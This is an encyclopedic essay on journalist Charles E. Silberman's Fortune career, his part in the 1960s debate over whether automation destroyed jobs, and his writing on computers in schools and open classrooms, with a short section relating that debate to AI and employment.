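# Charles E. Silberman: Fortune editor, social critic and author

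## Silberman's career at Columbia, at Fortune and as an author

Charles Eliot Silberman (January 31, 1925 – February 5, 2011) was an American journalist and author who wrote for general readers about race, automation, schools, crime and the position of American Jews. He trained as an economist at Columbia University, worked for about two decades at the business magazine Fortune, and published six books between 1964 and 1985. The first, *Crisis in Black and White*, spent nine weeks on the New York Times best-seller list.

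He came to each of these fields as a reporter with some background in economics, and was not a specialist in most of them. He stayed with each subject for years if he could, and wrote for people who would not read the research themselves. Most of the books appeared during a public argument about their subject. *The Myths of Automation*, for instance, came out when many Americans expected automation (the word then covered machines that control their own operation, including computers in factories and offices) to put millions out of work. Silberman argued that they were exaggerating.

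### From economics to journalism

Silberman was born in Des Moines, Iowa, and grew up in New York City. During the Second World War he served in the Navy aboard a minesweeper in the Pacific. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Columbia in 1946, at twenty-one, and did graduate work there, according to the Bend Bulletin's obituary, *Charles E. Silberman, 86, wrote of racism in the U.S.* (2011). The New York Jewish Week's obituary, which the Jewish news agency JTA carried, gives his field as economic history. Neither obituary mentions a doctorate. He taught at Columbia and at City College of New York, and left teaching for Fortune in 1953.

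In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Silberman's first book introduced him as "a trained social scientist and an editor of Fortune Magazine". Both descriptions are fair, but "editor" had a peculiar meaning at Fortune.

### Fortune and its writer-editors

Henry Luce, who had already started the news weekly Time with Briton Hadden, launched Fortune with an issue dated February 1930, a few months after the stock market crash. It cost a dollar when the Sunday New York Times cost a nickel, as Daniel Okrent notes in *How the world really works* (2005), a short history of the magazine. Luce thought the business press was thin, full of inspirational essays and articles ghostwritten for famous executives. He wanted handsome reporting that would show "Industrial Life in ink and paper and word and picture", a hope quoted in an anniversary essay by Fortune (2025).

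Most of this appeared in what Fortune's staff called the "company story", a long portrait of a single large firm. The first, on the meatpacker Swift & Company, had a full-page picture of a hog showing what the company would do with each part. Luce later said the picture was there to prove that the magazine dealt in real things, not abstractions.

As the Depression dragged on and power moved from Wall Street to Washington, *Fortune*'s editors began to examine government as closely as business, and in the early 1930s they leaned toward the New Deal, according to Time's *Nation: He Ran the Course*, an account of Luce's life. After the war Luce changed the emphasis again. Okrent quotes his new mission for the magazine as helping in the "successful development of American business enterprise at home and abroad". So when Silberman joined the monthly in 1953, it was openly on the side of business,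 but it had also covered politics and the wider economy for twenty years.

The working methods of Fortune's writers are best documented for the generation before Silberman's. John Chamberlain, who joined in 1936 and stayed eight years, described them in *A Reviewers Notebook* (1981), a column for the Foundation for Economic Education. Luce had decided that business writers lacked imagination and that intellectuals found business boring, so he hired poets and novelists, whom the masthead listed as editors. They visited factories, mines and board rooms and wrote long articles about what they found. Researchers, all of them women in Chamberlain's telling and many with experience in business, checked the drafts and cut back the more florid departures from fact. The managing editor might then rewrite large sections in his own style, which at least one colleague resented. Some of this may have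 changed by 1953, but Fortune still gave its writers the title of editor. When the magazine Current printed part of Silberman's book on race in December 1964, it identified him as a member of Fortune's board of editors.

Silberman was on Luce's payroll, and employers had an obvious interest in what he wrote about machines and jobs, so it is reasonable to ask whether he could write freely. Chamberlain recalls that nobody tried to convert him to anything. Luce held that the "profit system was a fact, not a cause", and expected writers to set out the fact and leave the philosophy to the reader. Chamberlain also says that visits to corporations wore down the socialist leanings of nearly everyone who wrote for the magazine. Among the nineteen former writers who contributed to a volume of memoirs, the exceptions were the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the critic Dwight Macdonald. His account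 suggests both that the magazine employed dissenters and that the work tended to change their views.

Silberman's own record, which is better evidence than other people's memories, shows that his job at Fortune had not made him timid about property owners. In 1964, while he sat on the magazine's board of editors, he published a book with Random House that included an admiring account of slum tenants who withheld their rent and picketed their landlords' homes. Because the account appeared in a book and not in Fortune, it is weak evidence of what the magazine itself would print.

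### From magazine work to books

Silberman's magazine work and books overlapped most on the subject of automation. In 1966 he won a Gerald Loeb Award, a prize for business and financial journalism, for "Technology and the Labor Market", according to *Loeb Award winners 1958-1996* (2013), a list from the business journalists' society SABEW. Lee Silberman, who won the year before for work in the Harvard Business Review, was a different writer. Also in 1966, Harper & Row published *The Myths of Automation*, which Charles Silberman wrote with other Fortune editors. Given the shared subject, year and colleagues, the book was plainly an extension of his magazine work.

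The company regularly published books of this kind. In 1968 its book division, Time-Life Books, released *The Negro and the City*, which was adapted from a special issue of Fortune on business and the urban crisis and does not carry Silberman's name.

Silberman's book on education, *Crisis in the Classroom*, may also have grown out of a Fortune article, but the link is less certain. In August 1966 Fortune ran *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door* (1966), which opens with a school superintendent in Mount Vernon calling public education "the last great stronghold of the manual trades". Fortune's website credits the article to a David Silberman, probably a mistake for Charles, who was on the staff and was about to spend years on the subject. Time's review of the book, *Education: Joyless, Mindless Schools*, reports that the study behind it took three and a half years. Since the book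 came out in 1970, Silberman must have begun the study in 1966 or 1967, close to the date of the article.

Time still described him as a Fortune editor when it reviewed *Crisis in the Classroom*. He left in the early 1970s to write books full time, so half of his six books date from his years on the staff. In order, they are:

- *Crisis in Black and White* (Random House, 1964), on the history of racial oppression in the United States and its effects on the prospects of black Americans.
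- *The Myths of Automation* (Harper & Row, 1966), with other editors of Fortune, on whether machines were destroying jobs.
- *Crisis in the Classroom: The Remaking of American Education* (Random House, 1970), on the state of the public schools. The Carnegie Corporation, a grant-making foundation, sponsored the study.
- *The Open Classroom Reader* (Random House, 1973), on the open classroom, an informal way of running a school in which children choose among activities and teachers guide them singly or in small groups.
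- *Criminal Violence, Criminal Justice* (Random House, 1978), on the causes of crime and on the police, the courts, the prisons and juvenile justice.
- *A Certain People: American Jews and Their Lives Today* (Summit Books, 1985), on how Jews were faring in American society.

Some sources give different dates for these books. The Eulogizer, an obituary column at JTA, puts *Crisis in the Classroom* in 1971, the crime book in 1980 and *A Certain People* in 1986. The last two are the years of paperback editions. Vintage reissued *Criminal Violence, Criminal Justice* (1978) in 1980, and the paperback of *A Certain People* (1985) followed in September 1986. The 1971 date may have a similar origin. Publishers' names also vary. NYS Literary Tree, an online guide to writers from New York State, lists HarperCollins for the 1966 book and Simon & Schuster for *A Certain People*, while library catalogues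 list Harper & Row for the former and Summit Books for the first edition of the latter.

The Posen Library's *Charles E. Silberman*, a page in an online collection of Jewish writing, contains a larger error, giving 2001 as the year of his death. The obituaries all date from February 2011, and library catalogues agree with them.

### How he worked

Silberman researched these books on a larger scale than is usual in journalism. *A Certain People* took six years. For *Crisis in the Classroom* he had $300,000 from the Carnegie Corporation and visited more than 100 schools. (The Bend Bulletin has "Carnegie Foundation", but Time, writing when the book was new, names the Corporation.) That is a lot of schools for one reporter but a tiny share of the tens of thousands in the country, so his visits were much better evidence of what happened in particular classrooms than of how common it was.

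He often came back from such visits with a small scene that contradicted a large claim. Brochures he read at a new $3 million suburban school described the library as the building's "nerve center", but he found out that during the first year the children could go there only once a week, to practice taking books off the shelves and putting them back. Much like the hog in the first issue of Fortune, this is a concrete detail that readers will remember after they have forgotten the general point.

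He also read documents and talked to opponents. Silberman's *The Politics of Poverty* (1964), the extract in Current, concerns The Woodlawn Organization, a residents' group that the organizer Saul Alinsky had built in a poor black neighborhood of Chicago. Silberman quotes the group's internal memoranda, including one about rubbing "raw the sores of discontent" that its enemies liked to repeat. He also quotes members on how it felt to go to City Hall. He gives a fair hearing to Julian Levi, who directed urban renewal for the University of Chicago and thought that a group with a complaint about a shop or a landlord should take it to the proper city department. Then he openly disagrees with Levi, answering that slum tenants had been complaining to those departments for years and had got nowhere. The New York Review of Books credited him with "the rare virtue of detachment". On this evidence,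 he was detached in that he heard the other side out, but he still took a position.

In the same extract, Silberman wrote that the large foundations were "too frightened of controversy" to pay for self-help among the poor, and he was particularly critical of the Ford Foundation. A few years later, Carnegie funded his study of schools. This didn't really contradict his criticism, since a foundation needs much less courage to fund a study of schools than a rent strike, and the book he wrote was not cautious.

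Reading was the other half of Silberman's method. J. Michael Keating, a lawyer who oversaw prisons for a federal court in Rhode Island, described this in detail in *A Journalist Looks at Crime* (1980), his review of the crime book for the Yale Law Journal. Keating found few startling revelations in the book. Researchers had already tested most of its ideas, but they had published the results in reports that were "thick, dull, and ignored". Silberman read through the reports, worked out which findings were reliable, and arranged them so that a legislator or a judge might read to the end. To keep the book moving, he set short anecdotes apart from the text under the label "ITEM".

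For a decade, commentators had relied on a chart from a 1967 presidential commission that seemed to show that hardly any offenders went to prison. Silberman noticed that the chart counted juvenile offenses and misdemeanors among the crimes but left the people punished for them out of the prison total, so the ratio meant very little. His analysis involved careful reading and some arithmetic, not econometrics (the statistical estimation of economic relationships), although the Posen Library describes him as a political scientist known for econometric methods. Most of the studies in the crime book were other people's, and Keating calls Silberman's own contribution to the research "informal".

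A synthesis like this depends on which evidence the writer includes, and reviewers criticized Silberman's choices. Keating admired his general caution with research but thought the evidence on the courts was less clear than Silberman suggested, and found the book as a whole somewhat superficial. The sociologist Peter Rose made a more specific complaint about *A Certain People* in *Silberman's latest report lauds strength, success of American Jews* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1985). Silberman had asked Jews of every age and persuasion how secure they felt, and had read the studies of them, but had hardly looked at what gentiles thought of Jews. This is a strange gap, since he claims in the book that American society has accepted them.

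In that case he was also writing about his own world. Silberman was a lay leader in the Reconstructionist movement, a small liberal branch of American Judaism. He chaired the commission that produced its prayer books, sat on the board of governors of its rabbinical college, and helped found a synagogue in Manhattan. Those posts gave him access to the people he interviewed and long familiarity with them. They also put him among the country's most committed Jews, who were the least likely to tell him that Jewish life was fading.

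## Whether automation was destroying jobs

On March 22, 1964, a group of economists, scientists, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signers, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), included the chemist Linus Pauling and Tom Hayden of Students for a Democratic Society. They saw revolutions in weapons, human rights and production, and wrote mostly about production. Firms were combining computers with self-regulating machines, and the committee expected this to create "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor".

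The committee's word for the combination was "cybernation", which Donald Michael had coined two years earlier. In *Cybernation*, Michael (1962) complained that most people treated automation as one more step in a long history of labor-saving machines. He thought it so different in degree that it was probably different in kind, because a firm could now redesign a whole process instead of mechanizing one task at a time. Builders who automated, for example, would probably design buildings without bricks rather than use a mechanical bricklayer. He also expected that within two decades machines would do original thinking as well as most middle-level employees could.

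The committee argued that most Americans could buy things only because they had jobs. If machines took those jobs, the displaced workers would live on small benefits and buy little, so companies would make fewer goods and lay off still more workers. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked. As evidence, it pointed to unemployment, which had been at or above 5.5 percent so far that decade and was about 15 percent for teenagers and 30 percent for black teenagers. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out those who had given up looking.

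Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, wrote in *Commentary* in 1964 that technology was eliminating 200,000 American jobs a year. The basis for this figure is unclear. He introduced it just after explaining that private industry's own efforts had produced only 5 percent of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1963. That is also about 200,000 jobs, but they were gained over the whole period, not lost each year. He had better support in a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technology had removed over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959. A year later, in *Automation and the Unions*, Seligman (1965) gave 200,000 a year as a Labor Department forecast for manufacturing. He added that some private observers put the loss at up to 40,000 jobs a week, which would eliminate the work force by 1999.

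### Silberman's answer

Silberman replied in Fortune in January 1965 with *The Real News About Automation*. It opened by charging that automation's effect on employment had been "wildly and irresponsibly exaggerated, principally by social scientists", a line that the writer Jack Ludwig (1966) quoted with some irritation. The sociologist Daniel Bell repeated a different line that August in *The Bogey of Automation*, an essay for The New York Review of Books. Silberman had written, in italics, that ten years after computers came into use, "no fully automated process exists for any major industry in the U ...", and he saw no immediate prospect of one.

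This was true, but it did not settle much. Michael protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books that no serious student of the subject expected full automation soon, and that unemployment would be desperate long before industry got there. A factory can put half its crew out of work without being fully automated. Ludwig thought the two camps were talking about different times, with one warning of what full automation could do and the other pointing to how little limited automation had done. That fairly describes much of the quarrel. Still, the committee had written of machines that would need "little cooperation from human beings", so Silberman had not invented the position he was attacking.

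He wrote further articles on the subject, one of which won the Loeb Award, and returned to it in *The Myths of Automation*. According to the Kirkus reviewer, Silberman challenged Michael, the Ad Hoc Committee and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The reviewer reported that he also argued that the share of workers in blue-collar jobs was rising, contrary to the forecasts, and that young people were out of work because there were suddenly so many of them.

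The blue-collar claim holds only over a short period, if at all. The share of workers in manual jobs fell from 41 percent in 1947 to 36 percent in 1964, according to *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of a commission that Congress had set up to study automation. Factories were hiring again during the boom that began in the early 1960s, and Silberman may have mistaken this for a lasting change.

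His argument about young workers was stronger. The labor force had grown by about 1 percent a year between 1947 and 1953, when the small generation born in the 1930s was coming of age. The commission expected it to grow by 1.9 percent a year for the rest of the 1960s. An economy that isn't growing quickly will have trouble employing so many new workers, with or without computers. But the size of a generation cannot explain why black teenagers were unemployed at twice the rate for teenagers as a whole.

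### The sum both sides did

In this debate, productivity meant output per hour of work. Suppose 70 million people are employed and productivity rises by 3 percent in a year. If the country produces no more than before, employers need only 70 million divided by 1.03, or about 68 million workers. The economy must therefore create about 2 million jobs a year to keep the same number of people employed. Bell also expected the labor force to grow by about 1.5 million a year until 1970, which would add to the number of jobs needed.

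Seligman had already done almost the same calculation. He multiplied 60 million private-sector workers by productivity growth of 3.6 percent and got 2.1 million jobs a year. The alarming private estimate of 40,000 jobs a week also comes to about 2 million a year, so it probably came from the same calculation, which leaves out growth in output. The 2 million was the number of jobs that would have disappeared if Americans had bought no more goods and services than the year before, not a count of jobs actually lost.

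The commission made the same point with growth rates. To keep unemployment from rising, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labor force combined, minus any fall in working hours. For the coming years, the commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8 percent a year, the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent, and hours to fall by 0.3 or 0.4 percent, so output would have to grow by a little over 4 percent a year. Output had grown by 5.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4 percent from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment had risen. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise.

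### Too little spending or the wrong skills

Everyone agreed that the country needed more output, but they disagreed about whether more spending would produce it and whether the unemployed could do the new jobs.

Silberman's allies blamed weak aggregate demand. Households, firms and the government, they said, were not buying enough to keep everyone employed, and the remedy was to cut taxes or raise public spending. Their opponents said the unemployment was structural. They argued that a laid-off miner could not become an engineer, however much people spent, because he had the wrong skills and often lived in the wrong place. Seligman thought that trying to cure hard-core unemployment with the 1964 tax cut was like lighting a match to Antarctica. He had little faith in retraining either. Of 65,000 people who enrolled in the main federal program, only 27,500 were trained in 1963, and 17,000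 of them used the training.

Bell noticed that the structural view had attracted odd allies. Conservatives and Federal Reserve officials liked it because, if the unemployed merely needed training, the government had no reason to run a deficit. Writers on the left liked it because it suggested that ordinary economic policy could not rescue the system.

The best evidence for the structural view came from Charles Killingsworth, a professor at Michigan State. According to a May 1964 review in The New York Review of Books, he found that between 1950 and 1962 the unemployment rate of college graduates fell by more than 36 percent, while that of people with only a grade-school education rose by 13 percent. Killingsworth also argued that the familiar story of Henry Ford did not apply to the 1960s. Ford cut the labor in a car by 90 percent and ended up employing far more people, but he was selling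 to a market that had barely begun to grow. By the 1960s most families who wanted a car had one, and automating Detroit's factories neither made cars cheaper nor increased sales much.

Bell replied by citing Robert Solow, an economist at MIT. If particular skills and places were becoming obsolete, unemployment should have become more uneven. But Solow found no increase in regional differences between 1950 and 1960, and no shift in how unemployment was divided among occupations and industries. This doesn't quite refute Killingsworth, who had grouped people by schooling. Both could be right if employers were using diplomas to choose among too many applicants.

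The commissioners, including Solow, thought this was what had happened. They described the labor market as a line, with the workers employers liked best at the front. When business is slow, employers hire only from the front, leaving the least educated at the back whether or not they could do the work. Employers go further down the line as business picks up. If the commissioners were right, a boom should have helped the least educated most, whereas under the structural view it should have largely passed them by.

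The boom that followed the tax cut of early 1964 was a reasonable test. During 1965 unemployment changed as follows, by years of schooling:

| Schooling | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Unemployment fell most among the least educated, both in percentage points and proportionally. They probably hadn't just stopped looking for work, since total employment rose by 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965. They were still four times as likely as college graduates to be unemployed, so education had a large effect on who was out of work, but much less on how many people were.

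### Whether computers had changed anything yet

Silberman and Bell also addressed the claim that machines were improving faster than ever. Bell thought nobody could measure this directly, so he used productivity instead. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3 percent a year since. Much of the acceleration came from farming, where productivity grew by 5.7 percent a year as surplus workers left for the factories. Bell put the postwar rate in manufacturing, where one would expect to find automation, at only 2.5 percent.

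The Ad Hoc Committee had relied on 1961 to 1963, when productivity grew by more than 3.5 percent a year. Michael criticized Bell by citing a warning from the productivity expert Solomon Fabricant that results depend on which five years one picks. The warning applies more strongly to the committee, which had picked only three years, all just after a recession. Michael also objected that cybernation was new and had reached few workplaces, so an average over the whole economy would hide it. This objection is harder to answer. He illustrated it with the Secretary of Labor's joke about a man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a deep freezer, who is comfortable on average.

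Bell also cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which employed almost half of all civilian workers. He wrote that in 16 of them there was no likelihood of "computerization" in the next decade, and that six more would use computers only in their offices. The other 14 might use them to control production, and eight of those were already highly mechanized, like oil refining.

Michael said that people he had asked about the study did not recognize this description of it, and that nobody could make such forecasts. Bell's reply, also in The New York Review of Books, was bad-tempered ("Quel chutzpah") but partly conceded the point. He insisted that the study did cover machines likely to affect the need for labor, but he now said that for 16 industries it contained "no reference" to computers being of use, which is a weaker claim than a finding that they would not be used. Michael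 was right about this, but he was inconsistent in dismissing all such forecasts as speculation while making his own.

The other piece was a Civil Service Commission survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees. The government had automated its paperwork as eagerly as anyone, yet over three years computers displaced only 1,628 people, or about one in 800. The agencies moved 77 percent of them to other work at the same level, and at most 2 percent, around 30 people, lost their jobs.

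Bell admitted that the result was so mild because the federal government was growing, and that automation still meant fewer new openings. Critics of automation called this "silent firing". A company that stops hiring has no displaced workers to report, but it hurts the young people who never get in. The survey is good evidence that computers were not pushing clerks out of government offices, but it could not count the clerks whom the agencies would otherwise have hired.

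Other critics attacked Silberman's motives. Dissent's *Notebook* found it curious that Fortune, Look and The New York Times had all published cheerful articles on automation within a few days of each other, and accused them of distortion and ignorance. Ludwig noticed the same cluster and connected it with the President's appointment of the automation commission in December 1964. That news would explain the timing without any coordination. As the critics suspected, Fortune's readers had an interest in hearing that machines were harmless, which is a reason to check Silberman's figures but is not evidence that they were wrong.

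### After 1965

James Robinson wrote in the Detroit Free Press, "This was the year when automation was supposed to take over," recalling predictions that unemployment would hit 10 percent in 1965. By February 1966 the rate was 3.8 percent, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

That month the commission published its report. The commissioners concluded that high unemployment after the Korean War had come from spending that failed to keep up with productivity and the labor force, not from faster technological progress. They summarized their view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The report broadly vindicated Silberman, but it was not an independent check because Bell, who agreed with him, was one of the commissioners.

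Michael had asked whether the United States could have full employment without a war, and by 1966 it was fighting in Vietnam. The commissioners acknowledged that military spending was pushing unemployment down further, but credited the fall from 5.4 to about 4 percent to tax cuts and other fiscal policies since early 1964. Bell pointed out that West Germany, Japan and much of Western Europe had had full employment for ten years in peacetime. The war makes the American figures a less reliable test, but they are still strong evidence against the idea that machines had made full employment impossible.

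The commissioners were also less relaxed about automation than the word "myths" suggests. They rejected complacency as firmly as alarm, and noted that there were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. They recommended that the government become the employer of last resort and guarantee families a minimum income. The Ad Hoc Committee had asked for something similar for quite different reasons.

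Factory employment in the United States peaked at about 19.5 million in 1979 and was below 12 million by 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Economists still argue about how much of the decline was due to machines and how much to imports. The economy was already more open to trade in the 1980s than in the 1950s and 1960s, as a 1987 volume from the National Academies Press emphasized, and this made productivity more important for keeping jobs in the country. The permanent mass unemployment that the committee had feared did not occur, because work in services grew, though Seligman's forecast was fairly accurate for men in steel towns.

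### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to artificial intelligence as to punched cards. If AI raises output per hour, employment holds up only if output grows too, and a government can still add to spending when private demand is weak. To find out whether AI is replacing workers on a large scale, it makes sense to look first at productivity, as Bell did, and then at hiring in the most exposed occupations, especially of young people. Michael's objection to averages and the problem of silent firing both apply to that hiring.

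Silberman's observation about the machines no longer holds. He was reassuring in 1965 partly because computers could do little without people. AI systems now write software and carry out long office tasks with little supervision, which is roughly what Michael had predicted for the early 1980s. The economist Herbert Simon, who answered Seligman in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, expected machines to become this capable and was still not worried about jobs. As Bell explained Simon's reasoning, if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, because people keep the work where the machines' advantage is smallest. This shows only that people will have work, not that it will pay enough to live on.

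A reviewer of the commission's report illustrated the difficulty in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 with a fable about horses. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1910, and their hours had been getting shorter and their rations better. A commission of horses would have projected these trends and recommended more spending on oats. Trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of demand could have saved their jobs. The reviewer added that any horse with stocks and bonds would have done very well, and thought the real question was how to divide income between people who own the machines and people who work for a living. Silberman's case against the alarmists of 1965 was sound, but it left that question open.

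## What was wrong with American schools, and what computers could do for them

Silberman thought computers would put few people out of work, and he expected the same for teachers. In his August 1966 Fortune article, *Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door*, he wrote that machines could take over the drill that filled much of the school day, leaving teachers free to lead discussions and work with children individually. Fortune's website gives the author's first name as David, but scholars who later cited the article credited Charles.

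Companies had just begun to see schools as a market. A 1965 federal law gave schools large grants for books and audiovisual equipment, and electronics manufacturers began merging with textbook publishers. When RCA merged with Random House, Silberman's own publisher, RCA's chairman explained, "They have the software and we have the hardware." Silberman commented that, for education, neither side had either yet. He was casting doubt on a business that his employer, Fortune's owner Time Inc., had just entered by forming an education company with General Electric. Few executives seem to have listened. According to ASCD's *Mad Rushes Into the Future*, a later account of school technology, large firms that knew little about education repeatedly believed their own fantasies about the market, even when subordinates were skeptical.

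### Programmed instruction and the computer

Most experiments in teaching by computer started from programmed instruction, which the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner and others had developed in the 1950s. Skinner defined learning as a change in behavior. He believed that a teacher could produce any behavior by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it, if the reward came at once. The reward was corn for his pigeons, and for a child it might be candy, praise, or just the satisfaction of being right.

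To write a program, a programmer first sets a measurable goal, then breaks the material into small steps called frames, with 30 to 100 for each hour of work. Each frame has a statement or two followed by a question, which the student must answer correctly before going on. A frame in a grammar program might explain that a noun names a person, place or thing, and ask for the noun in a short sentence. Answers must be brief, such as a missing word or a choice among four, because students check their own. If a student fails to learn, the programmer blames the program. By 1966 most programmers had given up "teaching machines", which only uncovered the answer and moved on to the next frame. They used books instead, with the answers in a margin that the student covered with a ruler.

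Silberman thought programmed instruction useful but narrow. It suited industry and the armed forces, where instructors knew exactly what they wanted people to do and trainees had a reason to learn it. Nobody could say so precisely what behavior a course on Shakespeare should produce. The tiny steps would bore imaginative students, and a child who saw one right answer in every frame might conclude that every question has only one.

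Programs were also expensive. A good one cost $2,000 to $6,000 for each hour of student material, though a publisher would pay this only once and could spread it over every child who used the program. Donald Cook, who managed applied research in Xerox's education division, advised writing programs only for units of five to fifteen hours, on topics like multiplication tables. Such a unit would have cost $10,000 to $90,000.

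Programmed instruction did little to fit teaching to the child, either. Quick students finished sooner, but everyone went through the same frames. The computer excited Silberman because it could use a student's answers to decide what came next. He imagined a teacher with several programs for the same subject. The computer would help choose one for each student, based on what he knew and how he had done before, and change it whenever he ran into trouble. He even saw a benefit in the machine's impersonality, since a child who had failed for years could make mistakes without disappointing anyone.

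The hardware was not ready, since no computer could respond to spoken orders or correct an essay with the usual misspellings. But Silberman thought the biggest obstacle was "our ignorance about the process of instruction". A good teacher can get by without a theory, but a programmer has to decide in advance how large each step should be and what to do about each kind of mistake. Psychologists knew a little about memory and less about transfer, the ability to apply knowledge to a problem unlike the one on which the student learned it. They did not know how to make all children want to learn. Patrick Suppes, who was running one of the leading experiments at Stanford, agreed in *The Uses of Computers in Education* (1966) that the main obstacles were not technological.

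Silberman expected the payoff to take five years at best, and more probably ten or fifteen. He advised anyone looking for quick profits to drop out.

### Crisis in the Classroom

The Carnegie Corporation had paid for a study of how colleges train teachers, but after visiting schools Silberman wrote *Crisis in the Classroom*, which covered nearly everything that happened to the children in them. The book sold over 300,000 copies, according to Danks's review of *The Open-Classroom Reader*.

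Silberman wrote that nobody could spend long in the public schools without being "appalled by the mutilation visible everywhere", meaning the damage to children's spontaneity, joy in learning and sense of self. His main charge was that schools put order before learning. At the suburban school with the "nerve center" library, children could not use the library at all in the second year because the part-time librarian had gone back to teaching spelling. In a fifth-grade classroom, as Time retold it, a black child raised his hand to ask a question, and the visiting principal told him to put his "dirty hand down" and stop bothering the teacher.

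He blamed this on "mindlessness", a failure to ask what schools were for, rather than on bad teachers. He thought most teachers were decent people in an impossible job, trying to teach children of every ability at once while also acting as timekeeper and traffic cop. Albert Shanker, the president of New York City's teachers' union, was delighted. In *Defending the Schools* (1970), he called Silberman a staunch defender of public education at a time when others wanted to give parents vouchers for private schools. Shanker had an obvious reason to like a book that blamed the system rather than his members, but he seems to have read it more carefully than newspaper writers did.

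Silberman's remedy was the open classroom. He reported that about half of England's primary schools were already close to his ideal. They had replaced rows of desks with work areas, and children moved about, talked and learned partly from one another. The teacher rarely lectured to the whole class but was still responsible for moving each child from one activity to the next. He also found American examples, including a Harlem school where the educator Lillian Weber had joined a corridor to the classrooms along it. He quoted the philosopher John Dewey, who said that education will always be "in the hands of ordinary men and women", and wanted to change schools so that ordinary teachers could do well in them.

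### What he changed his mind about

In a 1966 article, Silberman dismissed the school critics Paul Goodman and John Holt as impatient, "essentially anti-intellectual" romantics who seemed to want to abolish schools. He argued that children learn to talk without lessons because every family talks, but that no family knows more than a fraction of what else a child must learn, so someone has to teach the rest. He also credited Holt and others with showing that schools often prevented children from learning.

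Four years later he was still attacking both men, but now for their contempt for teachers. Anyone who read them, he wrote, might think "the schools are staffed by sadists and clods". He called this the snobbery of educated people toward the lower middle class from which many of them had escaped. But he had moved much closer to both men's view of what a classroom should be like, and Holt could have written the sentence about mutilation. They still disagreed about whether to keep the public schools and who was to blame for their condition.

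His view of computers changed more. In 1970 he wrote that the academics promoting new courses and computers had left the schools "largely unchanged", because like everyone else they seldom asked why they were doing what they did. According to Shanker, he also opposed relying on computers to individualize teaching, since this would tend to limit schools to whatever they could easily measure. In 1966 he had expressed that reservation about courses on Shakespeare, but had considered individual teaching the computer's great attraction. He probably changed his mind because he had since seen so many classrooms whose problems were not caused by a lack of equipment.

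### Objections to the open classroom

Shanker supported open classrooms, but in January 1971 he warned that publicity was turning a valuable idea into a "dangerous fad", in a column that the Albert Shanker Institute has republished as *Open Classroom Concept* (1971). No evidence showed that the method raised achievement in reading and mathematics, and he pointed out that Silberman had claimed only that children did no worse in these skills and gained in other ways. Shanker wanted every teacher to have a choice of method, and to attend a workshop for at least a semester before starting an open classroom. He wrote that a bad open classroom was the easiest kind of class to run, because the teacher need only put out the toys and turn the children loose.

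Good open classrooms were hard to run. The essayist Phillip Lopate, who was then teaching writing in schools, visited several in the San Francisco area and found that some young teachers were so eager to be liked that "the kids walked all over them". In *Witness to the Open Classroom Movement*, Lopate came to suspect that giving up authority worked best for people like the novelist or playwright turned teacher, who had plenty of other ways to hold a class's attention. This is a serious problem for Silberman, who had recommended the open classroom as a way for ordinary teachers to succeed. In 1966 he himself had explained that the new science and mathematics courses were failing because they "demand so much more of teachers than they can deliver".

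Silberman tried to supply practical help in *The Open Classroom Reader* (1973), a collection of 65 articles on what open classrooms looked like, why they worked and what teachers did in them. His wife, Arlene, wrote several of the articles. Danks thought the book answered the complaint that books like *Crisis in the Classroom* offered no solutions. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews found most of the selections rather remote from the tight budgets and overcrowding that more and more schools faced.

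The historian Diane Ravitch objected more broadly that Silberman had turned a way of teaching young children into an ideology that would revive American society, as Bradley (1999) reports in *Open to Innovation*. Silberman did write that schools could help to create "a humane society", a claim that no study of classrooms could confirm or refute.

### How well open classrooms worked

The largest American evaluation was of Follow Through, a federal program for poor children in the first years of school. Communities chose among several teaching models, including an open-education one, and the research firm Abt Associates compared their pupils with similar children outside the program. Direct Instruction, in which teachers followed scripted lessons made of small steps and corrected mistakes at once, came out best. It was the only model whose pupils gained in cognitive skills relative to the comparison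 children, according to Athabasca University's *Direct Instruction Evidence*, a summary sympathetic to the method. Direct Instruction has much in common with programmed instruction, so Silberman may have given up on teaching in small steps too soon.

In *No Simple Answer*, a panel of critics (House, Glass and colleagues, 1978) rejected the conclusion that "basic skills" models were superior. They argued that the tests favored those models, and that local conditions affected scores more than the choice of model did. Nobody had assigned communities to models at random, either. Supporters of Direct Instruction regard these objections as an excuse, and NIFDI's *Project Follow Through* accuses the U.S. Office of Education of suppressing the findings. The critics' points make it hard to say which model was best, but they give no reason to think that open classrooms were better at teaching poor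 children to read.

For his 1976 book *Teaching Styles and Pupil Progress*, Neville Bennett surveyed primary teachers in northwest England and found that only about one in six taught informally, which makes Silberman's estimate of half the country's schools look too high. Bennett then followed about 950 pupils of 37 teachers for a year. Those with formal teachers finished three to five months ahead of those with informal ones in reading, mathematics and English. One of the most successful classes was informal, but its teacher planned the work closely and spent a lot of time on basic subjects.

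Bennett's first analysis wrongly treated the 950 children as independent evidence. Children in the same class share a teacher, and one very good or bad teacher can raise or lower 25 scores together, so for comparing teaching styles the sample was closer to 37. Newspapers had been citing the original result for five years when Bennett, Murray Aitkin and John Hesketh reanalyzed the data in 1981 with this in mind, using a better method to sort the teachers into styles. The differences between styles were no longer statistically significant.

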